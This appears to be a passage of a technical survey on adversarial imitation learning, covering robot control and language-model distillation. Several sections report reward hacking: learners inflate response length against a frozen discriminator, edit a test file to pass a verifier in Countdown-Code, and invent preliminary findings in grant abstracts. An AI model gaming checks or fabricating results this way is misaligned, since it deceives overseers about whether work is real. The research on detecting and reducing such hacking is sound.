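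*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyses this game and several remedies. If the sides take turns, as they do in GAIL's loop, $y$ responds to the new $x$ and the point circles without spiralling outwards. The average of all its positions so far then approaches the solution. An extragradient step first makes a trial move for both sides, computes the slopes there, and applies them from the original point. From (1, 0), the trial move is to (1, 0.1), and the real move is to (0.99, 0.1). The learner starts moving back towards the solution one step earlier than it otherwise would, which turns the spiral inwards. The table gives the distance from the solution.

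| Method | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides at once | 1.64 | 145 |
| Average of those positions | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Taking turns | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Average of those positions | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |

Averaging helps only if the positions stay bounded. It also suits neural networks poorly, because averaging the parameters of two policies does not average their behaviour. The extragradient method needs two slope calculations per update, though Gidel and colleagues found a version that reuses the previous one. Their techniques improved standard image-quality scores by 4 to 6 per cent. Extragradient is less reliable when the slopes are noisy. In *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient*, Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2019) note that an established version diverges on this kind of game, and propose a different way of sampling to fix it.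 In imitation learning, the trial policy would also have to practise in the environment to provide the second set of slopes, which could double the amount of practice needed.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Real imitation games are more complicated than $xy$, but some of them provably converge. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, prove that several versions of GAIL reach the best achievable policy, under these main conditions:

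- There are finitely many states and actions.
- For any fixed policy, the training objective has a single, well-rounded peak as a function of the reward's parameters (it is strongly concave).
- Under every policy, the system forgets its starting state at a steady rate.
- Before each policy step, an inner loop brings the reward close to its optimum.

The number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^4$, depending on the algorithm. The convergence rates also contain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ or $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 10,000 or a million when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

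A humanoid has continuous states, and its discriminator is a deep network whose objective has no single peak. Guan and colleagues say that a suitable penalty easily satisfies the second condition, but for a deep network the penalty would have to be strong enough to outweigh all of the network's curvature. Practice is also far from meeting the last condition. GAIL takes one discriminator step per round, and engineers often slow the discriminator down further because a nearly optimal one would saturate on a small set of demonstrations.

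*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) covers neural networks, but Guan and colleagues note that it requires extremely wide ones and a special type of linear environment. It also assumes a limit on the density ratio between demonstrator and learner, which is very large when the discriminator saturates because the two really do differ. For more general settings, earlier work had shown only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be a good policy.

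*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proves that GAIL with an entropy bonus generally cannot settle at a perfect match with the demonstrator. The reward there is flat, so only the entropy bonus acts on the learner, and it pushes the learner towards more random behaviour. In the earlier two-action example, the demonstrator picks A with probability 0.8. With an optimal discriminator and an entropy weight of 0.1, the learner settles at 0.76, which is a small, steady bias rather than an oscillation. Many of the paper's experiments use Discriminator-Actor-Critic, whose learning algorithm has no entropy bonus, so something else must cause the oscillations in those experiments.

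### Damping the discriminator

A penalty on the discriminator's slope can stop the cycling. In the small game, the opponent's cost function has slope $y$, so a gradient penalty subtracts a multiple of $y^2$ from the opponent's score. Subtracting $y^2/2$ changes its update to $y\leftarrow y+0.1(x-y)$. The opponent's slope now shrinks as the learner approaches the solution, and after 100 steps the distance to the solution is 0.008, compared with 1.64 without the penalty.

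*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that, under suitable assumptions, penalties that pull the slope towards zero make training converge if it starts near the solution. AMP uses a penalty that pulls the slope towards zero. Training without a penalty does not always converge, and neither does training with the popular combination of a Wasserstein loss and a penalty that pulls the slope towards one. In the small game, this last penalty would keep $y$ near 1 or −1 even at the solution, which would push the learner past it.

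Wasserstein losses address saturation by measuring the learner's distance from the demonstrations with a function whose slope is limited. For example, if every demonstration is at 0, GAIL's divergence is at its maximum whether the learner is at 2 or 3. The Wasserstein distance is 2 or 3 respectively, so moving toward the demonstrations reduces the loss.

Blondé and colleagues argue that limiting the reward's slope matters most when the learner reuses old experience. Without a limit, the reward can peak sharply at the demonstrations, and small changes in state or action can produce enormous changes in the critic's predictions further ahead. In their experiments, the method learned nothing unless they limited the slope.

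C-GAIL damps the discriminator's output by subtracting $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$ from the discriminator's objective, which pulls $D$ towards one half. Luo and colleagues prove that training then converges if it starts near the equilibrium, but only for a one-step problem and only if the learner's objective is also corrected. That correction requires the demonstrator's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to estimate. The practical method omits the correction and has no convergence guarantee.

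It works well anyway. The table gives average returns and their standard deviations.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL | C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 | 1,937 ± 227 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,465 | 3,465 ± 151 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2,631 | 2,830 ± 265 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker | 2,631 | 2,672 ± 95 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |

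C-GAIL improves consistency most, reducing variation about five- to tenfold on the four harder tasks. Adding the penalty to Discriminator-Actor-Critic made learning five times faster on Hopper and reduced oscillations on Ant about tenfold. But behavioral cloning equals or beats C-GAIL's average return on every task except Ant, so these tasks are a weak test of whether stable adversarial training is worth the trouble.

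The penalty seems to work by damping rather than by preventing saturation. For a movement that only the demonstrator makes, the best $D$ under this objective is still 1 when $k$ is 2 or less, and 0.65 when $k=10$. Luo and colleagues found that $k$ values of 0.1, 1 and 10 all generally helped.

### The large comparison of 2021

By 2021, researchers had proposed so many stabilising techniques that it was unclear which ones mattered. Orsini and colleagues built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 500,000 learners on ten simulated tasks. They varied the choices together at random because how well a technique appears to work can depend on the other settings. They scored each learner by its average performance throughout training, which favoured fast learners.

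For the discriminator, they found:

- Spectral normalisation worked best overall. Gradient penalties came close, but so did dropout and weight decay, which are ordinary techniques from supervised learning.
- On the four easiest tasks, learners did very well without any of these. The humanoid and the robot-hand tasks did need them.
- A single hidden layer was enough.
- Without a technique that constrains the network itself, the discriminator did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the learner's.
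- It was best to compare the demonstrations with as much of the learner's past behaviour as possible.

The second finding contradicts the claim by Blondé and colleagues that a slope limit is necessary. They reply that dropout and weight decay also smooth the discriminator indirectly. That does not explain the good results without any of these techniques, although a very low learning rate may have a similar effect.

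Replaying old samples helps because a discriminator trained only on the latest behaviour can lose its ability to reject earlier behaviour, and the learner can then return to that behaviour. Language-model training uses persistent negatives for the same reason. A large memory also makes the reward drift more slowly, much like averaging in the small game. However, the reward no longer measures the current learner exactly. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) proves that training can converge without correcting for this, as long as the error from old samples stays under control.

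Some results depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained policies or humans. AIRL's logit reward was best with demonstrations from trained policies, and giving the discriminator both states and actions usually helped. With human demonstrations, GAIL's reward was best, and leaving out the actions worked better. Smaller, slower and more strongly constrained discriminators also worked better with human demonstrations.

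Orsini and colleagues suggest that the learner could not match human behaviour exactly. People sometimes pause to think, and the demonstrators decided for themselves when the task was finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. GAIL's bounded divergence limits the penalty for differences that the learner cannot remove. The human data came from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so the details may not generalise. The warning about human demonstrations is still relevant because GAIL, C-GAIL and many later methods got their main results with artificial demonstrators.

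In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms in a common set-up. Their main recommendation was to consider methods without adversarial training.

### Starting with a better reward

Orsini and colleagues also found that starting from a cloned policy gains little. Xu and colleagues, who take the first reward from the clone too, separate the effect of that reward from other errors. For $K$ rounds of training, $n$ demonstrations, $T$ steps, and $S$ states and $A$ actions, it contributes at most about

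$$\frac{C\,S A\,T^2}{K n}$$

to the learner's shortfall, leaving out logarithms. Here $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the clone and the demonstrator visit a state.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a random first reward contributes at most $2T/K$, so the new bound is smaller only when $n$ exceeds roughly $C S A T/2$. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, that is $5{,}000\,C$ demonstrations, and $C$ is very large if the clone drifts into states that the demonstrator rarely visits.

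Xu and colleagues tested eight simulated control tasks with three training runs each. When they pretrained only the policy, learning was about as slow as starting from scratch, and it was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the reward too made learning faster and steadier, most clearly for a two-legged walker that had to stand or walk. On four tasks, including two with a hopping robot, the full method came close to the demonstrator's performance with much less practice than earlier methods needed.

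### Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching

All these remedies leave the demonstrations unchanged. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that the demonstrations often cause saturation in humanoid robots. Engineers have to retarget recordings of people, converting them into joint angles for a robot with different proportions. Retargeting can produce feet that slide or sink into the floor and movements that exceed the motors' limits. No real or simulated robot can reproduce these artefacts, so the discriminator can identify the learner by their absence, however well it moves.

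Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching therefore has the discriminator compare the learner's movements with those of a second policy instead of with the recordings. It trains both policies from scratch at the same time. The second policy tracks the retargeted recordings frame by frame under an ordinary tracking reward. The learner performs a task, such as walking at a commanded speed, without access to the recordings. Since both policies obey the same simulated physics, the discriminator can no longer use physically impossible movements to tell them apart. Only the learner runs on the real robot.

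One discriminator can reward both policies. Its optimal logit $z$ is positive for states that the tracking policy visits more often than the learner, and swapping the two policies only reverses its sign. Rewarding the learner with $z$ reduces its divergence from the tracking policy, and rewarding the tracking policy with $-z$ reduces its divergence from the learner. Each policy adds this matching reward to its own reward, with a separate weight. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use nonnegative versions, such as GAIL's formula, so that the learner gains nothing by ending episodes early.

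Simulation tests compared the method with AMP and with a variant of AMP that used a recording of a finished tracking policy as its demonstration. The tests covered 12 clips on three bodies, with three training runs for each. The new method followed the clip more accurately than AMP on 7 of the 12, and the AMP variant did so on 6. Both improved on AMP most for cartwheels and kick combinations, where the variant was the most accurate. For walking and running, the original recordings were already feasible, so there was little to gain.

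The new method had the smallest gap between its discriminator's average logits for the two sources on all 12 clips. This shows that saturation was weaker, but the gap is not a fair measure of imitation, because each method has its own discriminator and the new method's no longer compares the learner with the recording.

Random noise seems to affect the logits more than feasibility does. Zhang and colleagues froze a trained tracking policy and varied the noise in its actions. Without noise, the logits separated much as they do in AMP, although every movement was feasible. When the noise matched the learner's own, at 0.05, the discriminator did little better than chance. They explain that noise spreads the tracking policy's movements over more states, so the discriminator cannot memorise a narrow set. Part of the reason may also be simpler, since the learner's noisy exploration makes its movements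 jittery and therefore easy to tell apart from smooth demonstrations.

The learner tracked most accurately at a noise level of 0.03, although the discriminator was worst at telling the learner from the demonstrations at 0.05. At 0.1 the tracking policy failed every time. A small logit gap can therefore indicate healthy training, but the smallest gap does not give the most accurate tracking.

Another experiment varied the weight of the matching reward, which the tracking policy receives for resembling the learner. The tracking reward changed little for weights between 0.15 and 0.75, and the matching reward stayed at about 0.69, its value at a perfect match, for every weight. When the tracking policy received only the matching reward, both policies failed the task. They still matched each other, but nothing tied either to the recordings, which shows that stable training can still produce policies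 that fail.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method on the PM01, a 42-kilogram humanoid robot about 1.5 metres tall. It walked, crawled, jumped on two legs, climbed stairs without sensing the terrain, got up after falls and performed a forward flip. It also climbed a 0.56-metre box after practising on a range of heights in simulation, although the recording it learned from was made for a 0.40-metre box. They show these results in pictures and video but give no success rates for the real robot.

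In the settings reported for these hardware policies, the tracking policy's matching weight is zero, so influence ran only from the tracking policy to the learner. The hardware results therefore support learning from a tracking policy that improves over time, but not rewarding both policies with one logit.

AMP did worse in simulation on the same tasks. It failed at the climb and the flip, and when learning to get up it got stuck propped on its head. For walking, where both methods had the same detailed task reward, the new method used less mechanical energy per unit of weight and distance at all three speeds tested. The difference was largest at 0.5 metres per second, where the new method used 1.83 and AMP used 3.74. These comparisons leave out the AMP variant with the finished tracking policy, so they don't show whether the two policies need to train together. Training them together makes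 each round 1.5 to 2 times as long.

The method does not solve collapse. Zhang and colleagues report that the learner sometimes moved forward instead of flipping, and often left out key moments of the recording. Task rewards and rules for ending failed episodes helped.

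## Language models trained against a discriminator that keeps learning

The learner is a language model, which takes a prompt $x$ in place of the robot's state and generates a response $y$. Most methods treat the whole response as one action. The next prompt does not depend on the last response, so every episode has a single step, as in the earlier two-action example. The demonstrator is usually a stronger language model or a collection of human writing.

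Behaviour cloning here means supervised training on the demonstrator's responses. The learner predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the demonstrator's preceding text, but in use it continues its own text, so its errors can compound. Companies that sell access to a model often return only text, without probabilities. The learner then cannot directly measure how likely the demonstrator is to write the learner's own response, but a discriminator can estimate this from samples.

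Reward models for language models usually learn from human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, a network learns to score the preferred one higher, and engineers freeze the network before the learner trains on it. A discriminator needs no human comparisons, because each response is labeled by who wrote it, and it can keep learning while the learner trains.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

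At Microsoft Research, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to chatbots. Their method is Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the learner with an extra output that gives a whole response one score, $d(x,y)$. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, $y_E$ from the demonstrator and $y_\pi$ from the learner, with the loss

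$$-\log\sigma\big(d(x,y_E)-d(x,y_\pi)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.31 if the demonstrator's score is higher by 1. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best score is the log density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GAD's reward is therefore the same as AIRL's logit reward, up to that constant.

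The learner trains with GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no second network to predict returns. It writes eight responses to each prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{d_i-\text{mean}(d_1,\dots,d_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(d_1,\dots,d_8)}$$

The prompt's constant cancels in the subtraction.

Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In a warm-up pass through this data, the learner cloned the responses while the discriminator learned to distinguish them from the learner's own. Two adversarial passes followed, in which both networks updated at every step. For a learner with 7 billion parameters, the final score was 50.8 with the full warm-up, 49.7 without the learner's part and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Cloning alone scored 49.2.

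To produce these scores, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the learner's from 1 to 10. The score is the learner's percentage of the two ratings' total, so 50 means the ratings are equal. If GPT-4o gives its own answer an 8, a score of 49.2 corresponds to a rating of about 7.7 for the learner, and 50.8 to about 8.3. The table shows the scores and average response lengths in tokens on the main test set, where the demonstrator scored 51.7 with an average of 329 tokens.

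| Learner | Score before | Score, cloning | Score, GAD | Length before | Length, cloning | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

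GAD also beat cloning on three other sets of prompts, where cloning raised the learner's score by at most 1.2 points and lowered it in 4 of 15 cases. In nearly all comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD's responses more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30 per cent of the time.

On this test set, GAD's responses are 13 to 33 per cent longer than the demonstrator's, while cloning matches the demonstrator's length closely. GPT-4o was told to consider "level of detail" in its ratings, so part of GAD's advantage may come from length. Ye and colleagues say that GAD keeps the original model's response lengths, but this is roughly true only on the other test sets.

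Later reruns had mixed results. Ma and colleagues retrained two of the learners and used three other judges. Averaged over four test sets, GAD beat cloning by 0.1 to 1.9 points for the Qwen learner and 1.1 to 2.4 for the Llama learner. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly small gains, and its smallest learner scored lower with GAD than with cloning on the main test set. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that GAD gained less than other methods that train on the learner's own responses. The suggested reason is saturation, which is likely in mathematics because the learner starts far from the demonstrator.

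Cui and colleagues identify another weakness in the pairwise loss. It trains the discriminator to separate the demonstrator from the learner, but GRPO needs it to rank the learner's eight responses. For a given average score, the loss is lowest when all eight scores are identical. When they are nearly identical, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation and magnifies the remaining noise. Throughout one GAD run, about 8.5 per cent of the groups of responses had a score spread below 15 per cent of the overall spread. Adding a penalty that spreads the scores out, and widening the larger gaps before GRPO uses them, raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter learner from 48.4 to 50.2.

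### Freezing the discriminator

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They compared ordinary GAD, which has a joint warm-up and two adversarial passes, with a version that used a frozen discriminator. In the frozen version, the learner first cloned the demonstrator for one pass through the data. The discriminator then trained for two passes to distinguish the fixed learner's responses from the demonstrator's. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the learner on its scores.

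After about 300 steps against the frozen discriminator, the learner began to write responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the demonstrator's average and close to the limit of 1,536. This is reward hacking, since the score rose while the responses became less like the demonstrator's. With the updated discriminator, Ye and colleagues saw no such hacking and report that training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

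One explanation is that the frozen discriminator is extrapolating. A cloned learner rarely writes 1,300 tokens, so little in the discriminator's training taught it to give such responses a low score. If its score happens to rise with length, nothing corrects this. A discriminator that keeps learning is soon trained on the long responses as examples of the learner's work, which lowers their score.

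A frozen discriminator would cause trouble even if its scores were exact. GRPO normally includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy. Suppose that the reference is the starting policy $\pi_0$ and that the frozen score is the exact log ratio between the demonstrator $\rho_E$ and $\pi_0$. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of the scores, the best policy is then

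$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\rho_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, this is exactly the demonstrator's policy. In the two-action example, where the demonstrator picks A 80 per cent of the time and the learner starts at 60 per cent, $\beta=0.5$ takes the learner to 91 per cent. GAD sets $\beta=0.001$, which raises the ratio to the power of 1,000, so the learner would pick A every time. The frozen test therefore combined a fixed reward with almost no penalty for moving away from the starting point. A run with a frozen discriminator and a much stronger penalty would show how much of the hacking comes from freezing alone.

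The two versions also differ in how their discriminators were trained. The frozen one trained for two passes against a single fixed learner, which may have made it overconfident or made it rely on incidental differences. GAD's discriminator trained for one pass against a changing learner before the adversarial stage. A cleaner test would start both versions from the same warmed-up learner and discriminator, and freeze the discriminator in only one. A third version could update the discriminator every few hundred steps, to show how much updating is necessary.

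The choice of checkpoints is also a concern, though more for the published scores than for the test of freezing. Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 48 per run. Among those with an acceptable response length, they kept the one GPT-4o scored highest, and they also used GPT-4o for the final scores. The highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate, especially for a method whose scores fluctuate. The length rule would also exclude any checkpoint at which GAD itself had begun to produce overlong responses. Human annotation helps check whether people agree with GPT-4o's ratings, but it doesn't address this selection problem if the annotators judged the same checkpoints.

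*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) reports a second comparison with a similar result. The learner had to write credible research abstracts without being told the field, and all the reference abstracts were biomedical. One reward came from a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to tell a real abstract from the learner's and was told that the real ones were biomedical. This reward rose steadily, but 125 of 128 final abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a discriminator that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed about as varied as at the start.

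This comparison has confounds too. The updated discriminator was a different model, Qwen3-14B, and had trained on the reference abstracts, whereas Haiku only followed instructions. Qwen3-14B also gave a probability for a single abstract, while Haiku gave a yes-or-no answer about a pair. Together, the two experiments make it likely that updating the discriminator prevents some reward hacking, but neither measures how much of the difference is due to updating.

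### Remembering old faults

As in robot control, a discriminator that trains only on the latest behaviour can lose its ability to detect earlier faults. Ma and colleagues give the example of a learner that shifts from inventing answers to refusing to answer. The discriminator then no longer trains on invented answers, so the learner may start inventing them again.

Their remedy is a pool of recent comparisons, each with its prompt, the demonstrator's response and an earlier response from the learner. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool. The learner still trains only on fresh responses.

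They illustrate the effect with two kinds of response. The demonstrator writes A 80 per cent of the time and the learner currently writes it 20 per cent of the time. Trained on fresh responses alone, an optimal discriminator scores A above B by

$$\log\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.2/0.8}=\log 16\approx 2.77$$

Suppose the learner wrote A half the time in the pooled responses. An equal mixture of old and new then contains 35 per cent A and 65 per cent B, and the gap shrinks to

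$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65}\approx 2.01$$

The discriminator still prefers A but reacts less to a temporary drop. It also adjusts more slowly when the learner improves. If the learner now suddenly reached a perfect match while the pool stayed the same, the reward would still favour A by 0.77 and push the learner too far towards A until newer responses replaced the old ones.

The pool held 4,096 comparisons, enough to cover only the last 16 steps, so the method smooths over recent changes more than it preserves a long history. Pooled comparisons replaced fresh ones, so the discriminator did no more computation than in GAD. Averaged over the four test sets, scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD's, depending on the learner and the judge. Scores were higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of learner, judge and test set, although these combinations share prompts and are not independent.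 In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below chance once, compared with six times for GAD.

### A learner that serves as its own discriminator

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, has no separate discriminator. Each round saves a copy of the model, $\pi_k$, and has the copy answer the training prompts. The model $\pi$ then trains to prefer the demonstrator's response $y_E$ over the copy's response $y_k$:

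$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_E\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_E\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_k\mid x)}\Big)$$

This is GAD's loss with $d=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_k)$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, argue that the resemblance is exact:

1. Adversarial imitation alternates between finding a reward $r$ that separates the demonstrator from the current policy $\pi_k$ and finding a policy that does well under $r$.
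2. If the policy step includes a Kullback-Leibler penalty with weight $\beta$, its solution is proportional to $\pi_k\exp(r/\beta)$.
3. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_k)$, plus a constant for each prompt. Every policy therefore corresponds to a reward.
4. Putting this expression into the reward's own training objective gives SPIN's loss. Training the reward and training the policy become the same step.

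SPIN's reward is co-adapted because it depends on the latest copy, but the responses it compares change only between rounds. If each round reached its exact optimum, the formula from the frozen test would apply with $\pi_k$ as the starting policy. With $\beta=1$, one round would be enough. With $\beta=0.5$, the learner in the two-action example would alternate between 60 and 91 per cent indefinitely, and with smaller values of $\beta$ the swings would grow. Stopping each round short of its optimum can prevent this.

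Li and colleagues point out that nothing limits the size of SPIN's reward. They replace the loss with a squared error that pulls the reward towards a fixed positive value for the demonstrator's responses and a fixed negative value for the copy's, much like AMP's least-squares score. In their experiments, SPIN's gradients started near 10,000 and then almost vanished, while the new version's stayed between about 10 and 100. After three rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, the new version beat SPIN by 0.8 to 3.6 points on four standard tests. Their convergence theorem covers the average of all rounds, not the final model that people would use. It also requires a bounded reward, which SPIN does not enforce.

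*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that keeps the comparisons fixed. It collects responses from the original learner once, before any training. After a short period of cloning, the learner trains on pairs that match these responses with the demonstrator's, using a loss of the same form as SPIN's. This is close to a single round of SPIN. SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average, and took about 4 hours instead of 40. Replacing the old responses with new ones partway through training lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen learner from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they were replaced.

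Chen and colleagues suggest that the newer responses are too good to be bad examples. Their result does not contradict the frozen test, because SODA's loss ties the learner to its starting policy much more directly than GAD's weak penalty does. They copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it, so small differences mean little. They expect SODA to work less well when the learner is nearly as capable as the demonstrator. Still, their result is the strongest evidence that this kind of imitation can succeed without a reward that keeps adapting.

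### When manner is easier to judge than correctness

A discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the demonstrator's responses from the learner's, whether or not it matters. Suppose the demonstrator uses headings in 30 per cent of its responses and is correct in 80 per cent, while the learner uses headings in 90 per cent and is correct in 60 per cent. If the two features are independent, the optimal discriminator's logit rises by 3.0 when the learner omits headings but by only 1.0 when it answers correctly. Correctness may raise the logit even less in practice, because the discriminator can easily detect a heading but might have to solve the problem to recognise a wrong answer.

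*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by changing the labels. The learner's reasoning is labeled positive if it reaches the demonstrator's answer and negative otherwise. Demonstrations with deliberately inserted errors are also labeled negative. The positive and negative examples then both include the learner's and the demonstrator's styles, so style no longer reveals the label.

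Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a verifier, a program that checks the result, for example by running tests on code. The learner's reward is zero if the response fails the verifier, and otherwise it is $D$, the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the response. The average reward is therefore the pass rate multiplied by the average $D$ of the passing responses. They use the probability instead of the logit because a negative logit would give a passing response a lower reward than a failing one.

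In a test on fixing bugs in Python programs, training on both the verifier and the discriminator raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping the changes about as small as a human programmer's. Training on the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the learner often rewrote the whole program. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy, as expected if the discriminator mainly judges style.

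The discriminator can also compensate for a flawed verifier. In Countdown-Code, the learner has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also pass the verifier by editing the test file. When trained on this verifier alone, the learner cheated in more than 96 per cent of cases, even with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1 per cent, while true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the learner. About 10 per cent of the demonstrations also contained cheating, so a learner that matched them exactly would have cheated more often than this one did.

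When Damani and colleagues added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, a cheating response still received the verifier's reward, and results on Countdown-Code were clearly worse.

For short stories, a language model that compared the learner's story with a human one replaced the verifier. The discriminator read summaries of plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short. With summaries, the share of the learner's stories that a second model preferred to the human ones rose from 2 to 22 per cent. Training without the discriminator did slightly better on that measure, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. Choosing what the summaries cover, like choosing AMP's input features, lets the designer decide what the learner imitates.

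### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many tasks have good example answers but no verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model to act as both learner and critic. The learner reasons before it answers. The critic sees the learner's answer beside the demonstrator's, reasons about them, and either says which is the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking correctly, the learner is rewarded for fooling the critic, and both get a partial reward for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess when the answers were equally good, which would make the learner's reward very noisy.

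The table gives accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle and on general mathematics, and the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the demonstrator's.

| Training | Puzzle, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Learned critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On the first two tasks, the critic has an advantage it would lack in open-ended work. It sees the demonstrator's answer, so in mathematics it can declare a tie whenever the two answers agree, which is close to checking against an answer key. The poetry result does not rely on this advantage, but it depends on GPT-5's preferences. The critic also needed a memory of earlier answers. Without it, the mathematics score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, about the same as cloning's score.

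Bou and colleagues set a harder test in which the discriminator sees one answer at a time, without the reasoning. The probability $D$ it outputs is the learner's only reward. They expected the discriminator to detect deeper differences as the learner removed the superficial ones. They used verifiers only for measurement and varied the discriminator's size.

| Task | Cloning | Verifier as reward | Smaller discriminator | Larger discriminator |
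|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formulas from molecular structures | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

A discriminator can train a model to answer correctly without a verifier, at least when answers are short and leave little room for style. The discriminator's small leads over the verifier on the first two tasks are unimportant because its runs lasted longer. Cloning did best on chemical formulas. On Countdown-Code, the larger discriminator had 32 billion parameters and needed 4,000 steps, which may explain why Damani and colleagues saw no such gain from a discriminator the size of the learner. Ye and colleagues found that a larger discriminator did not help GAD, but Bou and colleagues skip updates to their discriminator whenever it becomes too accurate, which may keep a large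 one from saturating.

Their last experiment returned to open-ended writing. A 32-billion-parameter learner, trained against a 235-billion-parameter discriminator, wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. Biomedical researchers, shown a real abstract and a generated one, judged the generated one to be real 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent before training and 21 to 37 per cent for three leading commercial models. Five language models made this mistake less often, 35 per cent of the time, but they almost never made it with the other systems' abstracts.

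As training went on, the abstracts increasingly argued from preliminary findings to a hypothesis and then to experiments that would test it. The learner was given only a title, so it must have invented those findings. Real abstracts often report preliminary results, and a discriminator that sees only the title and abstract cannot check whether the work took place.

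## How reward and policy can go wrong together

A co-adapted reward can fail without any sign of trouble during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained two policies together without a tie to the recordings, the policies still matched each other, but both failed the task. This is an extreme case of joint drift, in which the learner comes to score about as well as the reward allows and further training changes neither the learner nor the reward much, but neither reflects what the demonstrator intended.

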